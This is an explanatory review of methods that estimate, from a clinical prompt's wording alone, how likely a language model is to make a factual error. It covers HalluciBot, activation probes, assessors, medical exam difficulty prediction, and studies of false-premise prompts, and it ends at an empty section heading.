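# Scoring Clinical Prompts for Factual-Error Risk Without the Model's Answers

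## What is an answer-free risk score?

An answer-free risk score estimates how likely a large language model is to make a factual error when answering a prompt. The score is computed before the model produces any part of its answer. A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. The prompt is everything the model receives, including the question, any details about the patient, and any instructions. A prompt is clinical when the reply could affect someone's health or care. Examples include "Can I take tramadol with my antidepressant?" and a two-page hospital note with a request to summarize it.

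A factual error is a statement that is false or fabricated by the standard of accepted medical evidence. Many researchers call it a hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that errors about doses, drug interactions or diagnostic criteria can lead directly to life-threatening outcomes.

### Who writes clinical prompts, and why score them

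Patients write many clinical prompts. KFF, a health policy research organization, found in its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that 25% of adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results.

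Clinicians write prompts too, though the available figures cover all kinds of AI, not only tools that take typed questions. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveys US physicians, and its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Nearly 40% use it to summarize research and standards of care, according to the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*.

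Language models are a growing source of prompts, mostly for testing other models. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,075 first-person mental health questions. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used software agents that rewrite medical questions in real time to provoke mistakes. Hospital staff can also ask a model to draft a prompt, then run it on many patients' records.

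Checking whether a model's answer to one of these prompts is right takes far more work than getting the answer, because someone qualified has to read it. Ni and colleagues had three annotators label every question with its answer, for a total of 6,225 readings before senior experts settled the disagreements. A trustworthy score available in advance would let a hospital use that expert time on the prompts most likely to get wrong answers. It would also allow triage in live use. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, a test suite for predictors of model failure, mention rejecting a risky prompt, redirecting it to a more reliable system or having a person supervise.

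A risk score can also be used to choose among drafts of a prompt. In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) built a classifier called HalluciBot that can rank several rewordings of a question by estimated risk, so that only the lowest-risk version goes to the model. They worked with general question sets, not clinical ones.

### Factual error, omission and harm

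Suppose a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant asks for the maximum daily dose of over-the-counter ibuprofen for back pain, and the model's answer is only "1,200 mg". That figure is correct for adults in general, but doctors advise against ibuprofen this late in pregnancy because it can damage the fetus's kidneys and circulation. Leaving out this warning is an omission, which means that something clinically necessary is missing from the answer. If the answer had included the claim that ibuprofen is safe until delivery, it would contain a factual error. Harm is the injury that follows if she acts on the answer. The omission could cause harm, whereas a wrong date for the drug's invention would be a factual error that harms nobody.

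Researchers make these distinctions differently, and a score can predict only the kind of failure its makers counted. Ni and colleagues label factual errors and omissions separately. When Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, answered their questions about crisis and suicidality, 4.3% of the answers contained factual errors and 36.2% contained omissions. The factual-error rate across all topics was 6.5%, so a score that perfectly predicted factual errors alone would rate the crisis questions as safer than average. *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, on a menstrual disorder, has a grade for answers that are "accurate but incomplete", which would fit the ibuprofen reply. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* counts a missing contraindication as a hallucination, just as it does a wrong dose, so the same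 reply would be a hallucination there. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* rates safety from 0 to 3, separately from its count of unsupported facts.

### The quantity the score estimates

Once the meaning of "error" is fixed, the target is a probability:

P(error | prompt, model, settings)

The bar means "given". Settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and whether the model can search the web. The same model can answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next, so the target is a rate rather than a yes or no. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) defines this rate as the total probability of all the wrong answers the model might give.

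Nobody can list every possible answer, so the researchers estimate the total probability of the wrong ones. They draw ten answers at temperature 1, grade each automatically against a reference answer, and take the fraction that is wrong. They prove that no other unbiased estimate has lower variance, but ten answers still give only a rough estimate. If the true risk is 30%, the fraction will typically miss it by about 14 percentage points in either direction, which is accurate enough to tell a dangerous prompt from a safe one but not 20% from 30%. Grading only the most probable answer can be worse. That answer may be correct while most of the probability is spread across wrong ones, so the prompt gets a "safe" label although the model usually fails on it. The experiments used general question sets and five models of about nine billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

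A text-only score uses only the words of the prompt, so it drops the last two conditions and becomes P(error | prompt). The score is the same whether the prompt goes to a small free model or to the strongest one on the market. But every error rate depends on a model, so in practice a text-only score trained on graded answers estimates an average over the models and settings that produced them. For HalluciBot, those answers came from a single model, gpt-3.5-turbo, at temperature 1.0. OpenAI has long since replaced that model.

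The labeling rule can also change what a score predicts. To train HalluciBot, Watson and colleagues collected six answers per question, one to the original wording and five to paraphrases, and marked the question as hallucinatory if any of the six was wrong. A question with a 10% chance of error on each answer would be marked hallucinatory 47% of the time if the answers were independent. In their training data, 54% of the questions were marked this way. A high HalluciBot score therefore predicts at least one error in six answers, which is a much weaker prediction than that the next answer will probably be wrong.

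### Three levels of access

Methods for predicting errors take different inputs, and the least demanding take only the prompt's text. HalluciBot, one of these, is a small text classifier that can score a prompt for a commercial model whose inner workings are secret, without running that model.

With more access, a method can use the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier that works on them. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) records the activations at the last word-piece of each question. It averages them separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly and the ones it got wrong, then draws a line between the two averages. A new question's score is its position along that line. This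 method requires access to the model's activations, and the model has to process the prompt but doesn't have to write anything.

The remaining level of access is the answer itself. *HaluNet* (2025) describes a detector that uses the probabilities and activations a model produced while writing an answer to estimate whether that answer is wrong. An LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, can do a similar job from the text alone. The judge in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) receives both the prompt and the response and looks for false statements and gaps. Such methods are not answer-free, and they estimate whether a particular answer is wrong rather than how often the prompt leads to wrong answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw the same boundary by letting predictors in their benchmark use the model's activations but not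 its output.

### Scores from graded answers and scores from opinion

"Answer-free" means that a score needs no answers from the model when it is used. Most of these scores needed many answers earlier, because they were trained on past successes and failures. HalluciBot's training data came from more than 2.2 million sampled answers. The probe in *No Answer Needed* needed far fewer, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 graded trivia questions were enough for robust performance. They compared the probe with assessors, which are separate models that learn from past results to predict whether a given model will answer a new question correctly. Their assessors used only the text of the question as input, but were also trained on graded answers.

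Other scores are made without graded answers. An LLM judge rates how risky a prompt looks, or someone adds up points from a checklist of suspicious features. Ni and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o rate prompts from 0 to 3 for ambiguity, missing clinical detail, emotional load and three other qualities, although they used the ratings to explain failures, not to predict them. A rating of 3 for ambiguity is an opinion about wording. Even if that opinion is sound, the rating doesn't measure error risk until someone counts how often prompts rated 3 lead to factual errors.

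In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate each question on 18 rubrics they wrote, covering demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. These ratings only describe the question. To predict how a particular model will do on it, the researchers train an assessor on the ratings and that model's graded results. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, do much the same with 17 features of wording, which a language model detects and which they relate to graded answers from GPT-4o. A user who sees only "risk: 0.7" cannot tell whether the score is based on graded answers or is just an opinion.

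### How to measure a score's quality

Ten hypothetical prompts each have a risk score, a rank from an expert panel that ordered them by riskiness based on their wording, and one graded answer.

| Prompt | Risk score | Experts' rank (1 = riskiest) | Factual error in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3 | Yes |
| B | 80% | 1 | No |
| C | 70% | 5 | Yes |
| D | 60% | 2 | No |
| E | 50% | 4 | No |
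| F | 40% | 8 | Yes |
| G | 30% | 6 | No |
| H | 20% | 7 | No |
| I | 10% | 9 | No |
| J | 5% | 10 | No |

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for exact reversal. Here, the squared differences between each prompt's rank by score and its rank by the experts add up to 20, and the standard formula, 1 − 6 × 20 / (10 × 99), gives 0.88. That is close agreement, but the calculation does not use the last column. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports a correlation near zero, −0.065, between a measure of risky language and the rate of factual error over 300 answers to medical questions.

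AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does use the last column. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs, and the failure has the higher score in 17 of them, for an AUROC of 0.81. The experts' ranking gets 11 pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.52. A score can therefore agree closely with the experts even when their ranking is barely better than guessing.

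Sensitivity and specificity require a cutoff. If a clinic reviews every prompt scored at 60% or above, it catches two of the three failures, a sensitivity of 67%, and correctly passes five of the seven successes, a specificity of 71%. Lowering the cutoff to 40% catches all three failures but reduces specificity to 57%. When errors are rarer, a smaller share of flagged prompts are real failures. Ni and colleagues found 134 factual errors among 2,075 answers. At that rate, with the 60% cutoff's sensitivity and specificity, only about one flagged prompt in seven would be a real failure.

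Risk scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of all prompts scored 10% fail. The ten scores in the table add up to 4.55 expected errors, and the graders found three. This suggests that the scores run high, but ten prompts are far too few to be sure. Halving every score would lower the expected number of errors to about 2.3 without changing the order of the prompts, the rank correlation or the AUROC. The probe in *No Answer Needed* only ranks prompts, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone converts its output into probabilities. A ranking is enough to decide which prompts an expert should read first, but a clinic needs calibrated probabilities to promise that fewer than 5% of its unreviewed answers contain an error.

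## How well does the wording of a question predict errors?

A question's wording gives some indication of whether a model will answer it wrongly. In tests on general question sets, scores based only on the question's text usually predict errors better than chance, though sometimes only slightly, and they can lose most of that advantage on questions from an unfamiliar source. These tests used models from early 2025 or earlier. The closest medical evidence comes from attempts to predict which licensing exam questions people get wrong.

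### How HalluciBot learned

Watson and colleagues presented HalluciBot at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025. They began with 369,837 questions from 13 public collections. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, some with multiple-choice options, and some with neither. They instructed OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, to write five "radically different" rewordings of each question that kept its meaning, and to answer all six versions.

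A program compared every answer with a reference answer, ignoring capitalization and accepting partial matches. It labeled a question "error" if even one of its six answers didn't match. RoBERTa, a small language model built for classifying text, then learned to predict this label from the original question and a tag for its format.

String matching is a crude way to grade. A partial match could accept "unsafe" when the reference answer is "safe", and the program would reject "paracetamol" when the reference is "acetaminophen", although they are the same drug. The error labels also depend on the rewordings. In a comparison run, gpt-3.5-turbo answered each question six times without rewording and got all six right on 56.4% of questions. With rewordings, the figure fell to 44.3%, while accuracy on the original wording stayed at about 68%. So roughly 12% of questions carry the error label only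 because the wording changed. Either the model is sensitive to phrasing or some rewordings altered the meaning. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic rewordings may introduce noise.

### What the test result is worth

HalluciBot is usually reported to have an accuracy of 69.5% and an F1 of 76.0% on 22,854 test questions. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged questions that did lead to errors, with recall, another name for sensitivity. The published results omit the simplest baseline, a rule that predicts "error" for every question, so the first row below adds it.

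| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 59.3% | 59.3% | 100% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa without the format tag | 66.1% | 74.4% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| HalluciBot, default cutoff | 69.5% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| HalluciBot, cutoff lowered to 34.1% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% |

The rule is right 59.3% of the time because that share of the test questions, 13,548, carries the error label. Its F1 is 2 × 0.593 × 1 / (0.593 + 1), or 74.4%. At the default cutoff, HalluciBot's F1 is slightly lower than the rule's. Lowering the cutoff to the value that gave the best F1 on a separate validation set raised it to 76.0%, only 1.6 points above the rule's. The paper describes the 76.0% as a macro F1, an average over both classes, but the precision and recall in the last row give exactly that F1, so it is the score for the error class and can be compared with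 the rule's.

F1 is a poor measure here because it ignores safe questions that are correctly passed and, when errors are common, can be high for a method that flags nearly everything. HalluciBot looks better on accuracy. At the default cutoff, it is ten points more accurate than the rule and makes about a quarter fewer mistakes. The precision and recall at the lower cutoff imply an accuracy of about 69.0%. The same numbers give a rough estimate of AUROC. HalluciBot correctly passes about 66% of the error-free questions at the default cutoff and 49% at the lower one, and straight lines through the two corresponding points on the ROC curve give an AUROC of about 0.70.

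HalluciBot's predictions are informative, but not accurate enough for a clinic to skip review of the questions it passes. At the lower cutoff, it passes about 6,900 test questions, and about a third of those had produced at least one wrong answer out of six.

Some of the signal also comes from the question's format rather than its wording. The format tag given to the classifier shows whether gpt-3.5-turbo had a passage, a list of options or neither, and the model's accuracy on the original questions was 92.1%, 76.3% and 55.9% respectively. Adding the tag raised HalluciBot's accuracy on the validation set from 64.1% to 73.0%. It helped less on the test set, where 94% of the questions were multiple choice. Only 1,281 test questions were open questions with no passage, the format closest to what a patient types into a chatbot, so the headline result is very weak evidence of how well the classifier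 works on that format.

Watson and colleagues also found considerable confusion on questions where only one or two of six answers were wrong. These questions make up about a fifth of the test set and have the same label as those the model always gets wrong. A clinic would particularly want to be warned about occasional errors, because someone who tries such a prompt once will probably see a correct answer and trust it.

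### Which features of wording go with errors

HalluciBot's scores come without explanations. In *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), Watson and colleagues looked for explanations using the same 369,837 questions but a newer answering model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Linguists associate most of the study's 17 features with human confusion. These include nested clauses, rare words, negation and words like "it" that refer back to something else. The researchers added four numerical measures, including length.

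GPT-4o answered six close paraphrases of each question. A question counted as safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong. The researchers graded each answer with a weighted sum of an LLM judge's verdict (0.6) and two measures of text overlap (0.3 and 0.1), and counted a total above 0.5 as an error. The overlap measures can never change the outcome, because a verdict of "error" contributes 0.6 and the other two add up to at most 0.4. The labels are therefore the judge's verdicts, which avoids HalluciBot's problem with synonyms but introduces any mistakes the judge makes.

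The three categories have an order, so the researchers used an ordinal model:

log [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = τₖ − η

Here Y is the question's category, k marks one of the two boundaries between categories, τₖ is a constant for that boundary, and η is the sum of the contributions of the question's features. Raising e to a feature's coefficient gives its odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of being in a worse category when the other features stay the same.

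Lack of specificity had the largest odds ratio, 2.38. Suppose a question without this feature has a 20% chance of being risky, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of about 0.60, or a 37% chance. Complex clauses had an odds ratio of 1.76. Answerability, meaning the available information is enough to settle the question, had an odds ratio of 0.33, which would reduce the same 20% to about 8%.

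Answerability is hard to use, though, because it describes what a question asks more than its phrasing, and an editor can't add it without changing the question. Watson and colleagues treat it as a correlate of low risk rather than a cause because they had too few comparable questions with and without it. They had enough for specificity and clause complexity. Advice to name the drug, the dose and the patient's age therefore has better support than most advice on prompt wording, although the researchers did not test it on clinical prompts or show that adding such details prevents errors.

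Domain specificity had an odds ratio of 1.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but specialist questions are not necessarily as safe as everyday ones. The researchers describe the association as mixed and suspect that it depends on how well the model knows the field. Domain specificity would be of little use for sorting clinical prompts anyway, because nearly all of them are domain-specific.

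No single feature ranks questions well. The strongest rank correlations with observed risk were −0.274 for length, −0.272 for the number of clauses and 0.271 for lack of specificity. Each of these features accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the risk ranking. With so many questions, even a negligible correlation is statistically significant, such as the −0.013 for domain specificity.

Longer questions had a lower risk of error in the pooled data, but among open questions without a passage, risk rose sharply with length. The most likely explanation is that the pooled figure mixes formats that differ in both length and difficulty, so applying it to clinical prompts could be misleading. The odds ratios above come from a model that did not adjust for format or source. After the researchers adjusted for both, answerability was still the most protective feature and lack of specificity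 was still associated with higher risk. The directions of the associations also held when they left out one collection at a time.

Several features that confuse people barely predicted GPT-4o's errors. Rare words had an odds ratio of 1.10 and a rank correlation of 0.055, and superlatives had an odds ratio of 0.90 and a correlation of −0.012. The result for negation is less clear, with an odds ratio of 1.36 but a correlation of only 0.028. A reviewer who marks down a prompt because it is hard to read may therefore be penalizing features that have little effect on the model's errors.

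These findings do not independently confirm HalluciBot, because the two papers share lead authors, a question collection and the method of grading answers to several rewordings of each question. The later study extends the general idea to a second OpenAI model, but not to new questions.

### Assessors across many models

Assessors, which learn from a model's past results, have been tested more widely. Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard from the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They cite a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed for the assessor approach. They converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Combining the 41 models with four kinds of embedding and three classifiers gave 492 pairs of model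 and assessor.

Most of these pairs performed close to chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The most accurate language model in the set, the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered about 75% of the questions correctly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions a user could accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. The assessor rejects the riskiest questions first, and the user lowers the threshold until the error rate among the accepted questions reaches the limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions. The share fell sharply at 10%, and with limits stricter than 5%, which medical use would often need, it was close to zero for every assessor. Results were lower still when the researchers tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks.

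Zhou and colleagues got much better results with ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They tested 15 models, the newest being OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on output from DeepSeek's R1, and compared three kinds of assessor. The first used ratings of each question's demands on the 18 rubrics, plus an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. The second used word embeddings, and the third was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

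| Input to the assessor | Familiar tasks | Tasks absent from training | Benchmarks absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The embedding assessor did well on familiar material but no better than guessing on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.40, which is below chance. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so an assessor can do well by learning to recognize where a question came from without learning what makes it hard. This may also explain why assessors did so much better here than on PredictaBoard, where all the questions came from one test and recognizing the source was no help. HalluciBot may have the same weakness, because it kept each collection's own split into training and test questions, and its main test did not hold out whole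 collections.

A hospital's prompts would be a new source for any score trained on public question sets, so the last column is the most relevant. Demand ratings held up best there, with an AUROC of 0.75. They use only the question's text, but a language model has to read the question and judge its content, which takes more than counting clauses or rare words. The drop on new sources was larger for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With demand ratings, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong, and newer models would make that shortage worse.

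Calibration was also worse on new benchmarks. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, rose from about 1 percentage point on familiar material to 4 for the demand-based assessor, and from 4 to 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. An error of 12 points would make it impossible to promise a failure rate below 5%.

*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) proposes training one assessor on many models, then giving it a new model's results on a small reference set. The aim is to reduce the grading that each new model requires.

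### Predicting the difficulty of medical exam questions

Medical licensing exams offer a cleaner test of what can be predicted from clinical text, because exam boards know how many candidates got each question right. In 2024 the BEA workshop on educational technology ran a competition to predict the difficulty of 667 retired questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) summarizes the results. Seventeen teams submitted 43 sets of predictions. The winner's typical error was 0.299 on the difficulty scale, against 0.311 for a baseline that always predicted the average difficulty. The winner's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with actual difficulty. The baseline ranked 16th, ahead of more than half the submissions.

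More data had not helped much in earlier work. In 2019, Ha and colleagues used 12,038 USMLE questions and reached a correlation of 0.32, and no single feature exceeded about 0.11. They attributed this to how exam boards write questions. The guidelines tell question writers to cut irrelevant detail, misleading information, long-winded phrasing and grammatical hints, which removes much of the variation in wording that a predictor could use. Patients and doctors don't follow these rules, so the wording of their prompts might reveal more than that of exam questions, but we can't tell from the competition's results. Models pretrained on medical text did not solve the problem either, and they did worse than general-purpose models in the winning team's comparison.

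Recent language models do better when they judge the content directly. Xiong and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 31B compare pairs of questions and pick the harder one, with each question appearing in at least 40 pairs and each pair shown in both orders. They combined the results using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every question a difficulty value θ and sets the probability that question i is harder than question j at e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Although Gemma picked the harder question only about 64% of the time, the combined comparisons and basic features such as length gave a rank correlation of 0.425 on the 201 USMLE test questions, compared with 0.228 for the basic features alone. Adding signals from models that had answered the questions raised it to 0.447, but the gain was within the margin of error. *UnibucLLM* (2024), an entry in the original competition, also did better with model-written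 answers as an input. A predictor that uses these answers is not answer-free if they come from the model whose errors it is meant to predict.

Asking a strong model to rate a question's difficulty worked about as well. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, had 12 models rate each question from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a rank correlation of 0.443 on the USMLE questions and 0.488 on questions from the national exam for physician assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.394 and 0.421. These are large improvements on the 2024 winner, but the rankings are still far from accurate. The exam datasets also include the correct answers, which are not available for a new clinical prompt.

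The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of questions with their actual difficulty and asked it to work out what made some harder than others. The resulting rubrics emphasized misleading clues, several defensible options and facts that a candidate cannot work out from the case. None treated length, the number of options or the presence of images as a major source of difficulty. In one question, a woman who wants a copper IUD has a history of endometriosis, a blood clot, an ectopic pregnancy, chlamydia and Wilson disease, and the candidate must say which of these rules the device out. The wording is plain, but the question is hard because few candidates know that Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, rules out a copper IUD. Giving the rubrics to the models did not reliably improve their ratings, and the rank correlations fell on both exams for all five commercial models.

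These exam results concern how hard people find the questions, which is only loosely related to whether models get them wrong. Xiong and colleagues also had 13 openly available models answer the questions. Whether a model answered correctly had a rank correlation of at most 0.27 with human difficulty. A yes-or-no result limits how high that correlation can go, but the probability a model gave to the correct option had only a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.33 on the USMLE questions and 0.39 on the physician assistants' exam. Even a perfect prediction of which questions trouble trainee doctors would therefore only weakly predict which ones these models get wrong.

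## What have studies of clinical prompts found?

Studies of clinical prompts link factual errors to long or hard-to-read wording, and to false medical details that the prompt presents as true. The link with wording is weak, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one set of mental health questions. A false detail can raise the error rate much more, but a scorer needs enough medical knowledge to detect it. None of the researchers reported how well a score predicted errors on new clinical prompts.

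### Prompts built from four elements

Ni and colleagues built their 2,075 mental health questions from a user, topic, context and tone (UTCO). For each question, they sampled up to three facts about the user, such as an age group or being a caregiver. They added one of ten topics, a situation for context, and up to two of twelve tone labels, such as "hopeless" or "confused". About 29% of the situations came from real posts on support forums, and the team created the rest. GPT-4o turned each combination into a question of at most 300 words and screened out implausible ones, such as a retired person under 18, before experts reviewed those that remained.

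The results therefore apply more directly to prompts written by a language model than to prompts written by a distressed person. They also come from a single answering model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The rate of factual errors was 6.5% overall and ranged from 10.9% for questions about specific medications to zero for the 98 administrative and legal questions. A simple baseline is to score each prompt by the error rate for its topic. This baseline has an AUROC of about 0.63, based on the published counts, which cover 132 of the 134 errors. That figure is optimistic because the error rates come from the same answers that the score is ranking, but a more elaborate score for these prompts should still have to beat it.

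A prompt's topic may matter in other areas of medicine too. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) collected 212 chatbot answers to health questions from 34 people at a US university and had physicians rate them. The physicians rated validity lower in neurology, dermatology and internal medicine than in other specialties. However, only one physician rated each answer, and the internists who dominated the panel may simply have been stricter about their own field.

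### Longer and harder-to-read prompts

Ni and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree classifier to find out which features were associated with errors. This kind of classifier builds small decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting some of the mistakes of the earlier ones. The researchers then calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed to each prediction. Word count and whether the situation came from a real forum post had the most influence, with longer prompts and real situations raising the predicted risk. Reading difficulty and sentiment had less influence.

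SHAP values show which features a classifier relied on, even if its predictions were poor. Ni and colleagues report no accuracy or AUROC for the classifier on prompts held out from training, so their results don't show how well it would work as a risk score. One of its two main features, whether a situation came from a forum, would also be hard to use in a clinic, since the researchers knew this because they had added the forum situations themselves.

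Their second analysis compared matched pairs of prompts. Errors might be more common in long prompts only because people write at length about difficult topics, and matching can reduce that problem. In each of four rounds, the researchers set one element aside and used the other three to estimate every prompt's chance of leading to an error. They paired each prompt that had led to an error with a successful one whose estimated chance was nearly the same, or dropped it if it had no close match. Then they checked whether the element they had set aside differed within the pairs.

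In 76 matched pairs, prompts that led to factual errors differed significantly from successful ones in context, but not in user background, topic or tone. The prompts that led to errors had an average reading grade of 12.7, against 10.1 for the successful ones, and averaged 21.9 words, against 17.1 (p < 0.001 for both differences).

The differences in word count and reading grade may largely be the same finding, because the reading grade is a Flesch–Kincaid score, which adds 0.39 of a grade for every extra word per sentence. If each text were a single sentence, 4.8 extra words would account for 1.9 of the 2.6 grades. The word counts are also surprisingly low for questions that could run to 300 words. Ni and colleagues call this measure context length in one place and prompt length in another, so it may cover only part of the question.

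The difference in reading grade is highly significant but may still be of little use for prediction. The gap of 2.6 grades is less than half the standard deviation across the whole set, which was 5.9. If grades were normally distributed with that standard deviation among both failures and successes, ranking prompts by reading grade would give an AUROC of about 0.62, no better than ranking them by topic. This estimate also assumes that the 58 errors without a match would have shown the same gap.

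### Did the tone matter?

Ni and colleagues write in their abstract that failures were "most consistently associated with context and tone". Their classifier partly supports this. A "confused" tone raised the predicted risk of a factual error, while "guilty", "ashamed" and "numb" tended to lower it. But in the matched test of tone, no label showed a significant difference.

The classifier's result is weak evidence that emotional tone affects factual errors, because confused people may also ask longer or vaguer questions. The matched test could easily have missed a real effect, so it is only weak evidence against one. "Confused" appeared in 11% of prompts, so 76 pairs would include only about eight successful prompts with that label. Even if the label were twice as common among the failures, the difference would often not be statistically significant. Emotional tone may therefore affect factual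 errors, but this is unproven, and the abstract overstates the evidence for it.

A third analysis looked for other differences between failed and successful prompts. The researchers tried to match each failed prompt with successful ones that were very similar on all the measured features, including length, but only 61 of the 134 factual errors had a close enough match. GPT-4o then rated the differences on a scale from 0 to 3. Ambiguity averaged 2.77, missing clinical detail 2.65, and emotional load 2.00. One typical failure was "How long does depression last?", which GPT-4o suggested narrowing to a depressive episode in a particular group of people.

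This fits what Watson and colleagues found about unspecific wording in general questions, but it is still GPT-4o's proposed explanation for the failed answers. The researchers left it to future work to change one feature at a time and see whether the errors disappear.

### Prompts with a false premise

A false premise is an untrue or invented detail that the prompt presents as fact. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition into each of 300 simulated patient cases as a false premise. Physicians checked the cases. The researchers counted an error if a model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it.

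Without a warning, the six models tested made this error in 50% to 82% of answers. A warning prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. The abstract gives the 50% to 82% range for all conditions, but GPT-4o's 23% falls outside it, and Medical Economics (2025) reports the range for default settings. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random word choice was not the main problem.

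All of these cases contained a trap, so the 66% figure doesn't measure how often models err on ordinary prompts. To estimate that, it helps to know how common false premises are. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched 33,090 questions patients had posted on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. GPT-5 summarized the question each patient had asked and the question the clinician had in effect answered, then flagged the pairs that differed substantially. This produced 1,103 questions, or 3.3%, in which the clinician had corrected an assumption. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a physician found one missed case among 60 unflagged questions.

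In an example the researchers wrote to resemble these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. The toe is red, and she asks how best to remove a splinter she thinks is in it. She wrongly assumes she can safely treat this at home. An infected foot is an emergency for someone with diabetes, so a clinician would send her to have the foot examined rather than explain how to remove a splinter.

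Sambara and colleagues gave 100 of the real questions to five models. The last column of the table shows the results when they also told the models which assumptions were false.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered as if it were acceptable | Answered that way even when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
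| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

The first two columns add up to more than 100% because many answers were counted in both. GPT-5 would warn the patient and then give the instructions anyway. In three of ten such answers that physicians examined, the correction made up 5% or less of the text.

Some of these are not factual errors. Instructions for removing a splinter can be accurate but inappropriate for this patient.

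Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of traps in *MHB*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plant misleading details in medical conversations and write misleading questions about published case reports. One question asks what the "CRHI" of a patient's tumor would be and how it guides treatment, although no such index exists. Other traps involve outdated treatments, fabricated guidelines or unsafe advice earlier in the conversation.

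Reported hallucination rates for the six models ranged from 29.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 59.0% (Qwen3-235B). These rates are the share of grading criteria that the answers failed, not the share of answers with an error. Each test case has about four criteria, some of which require the answer to include specific information. For instance, an answer to the CRHI question has to discuss the patient's kidney function, so leaving that out would count toward the "hallucination" rate. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, graded the answers.

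### Results for models from 2026

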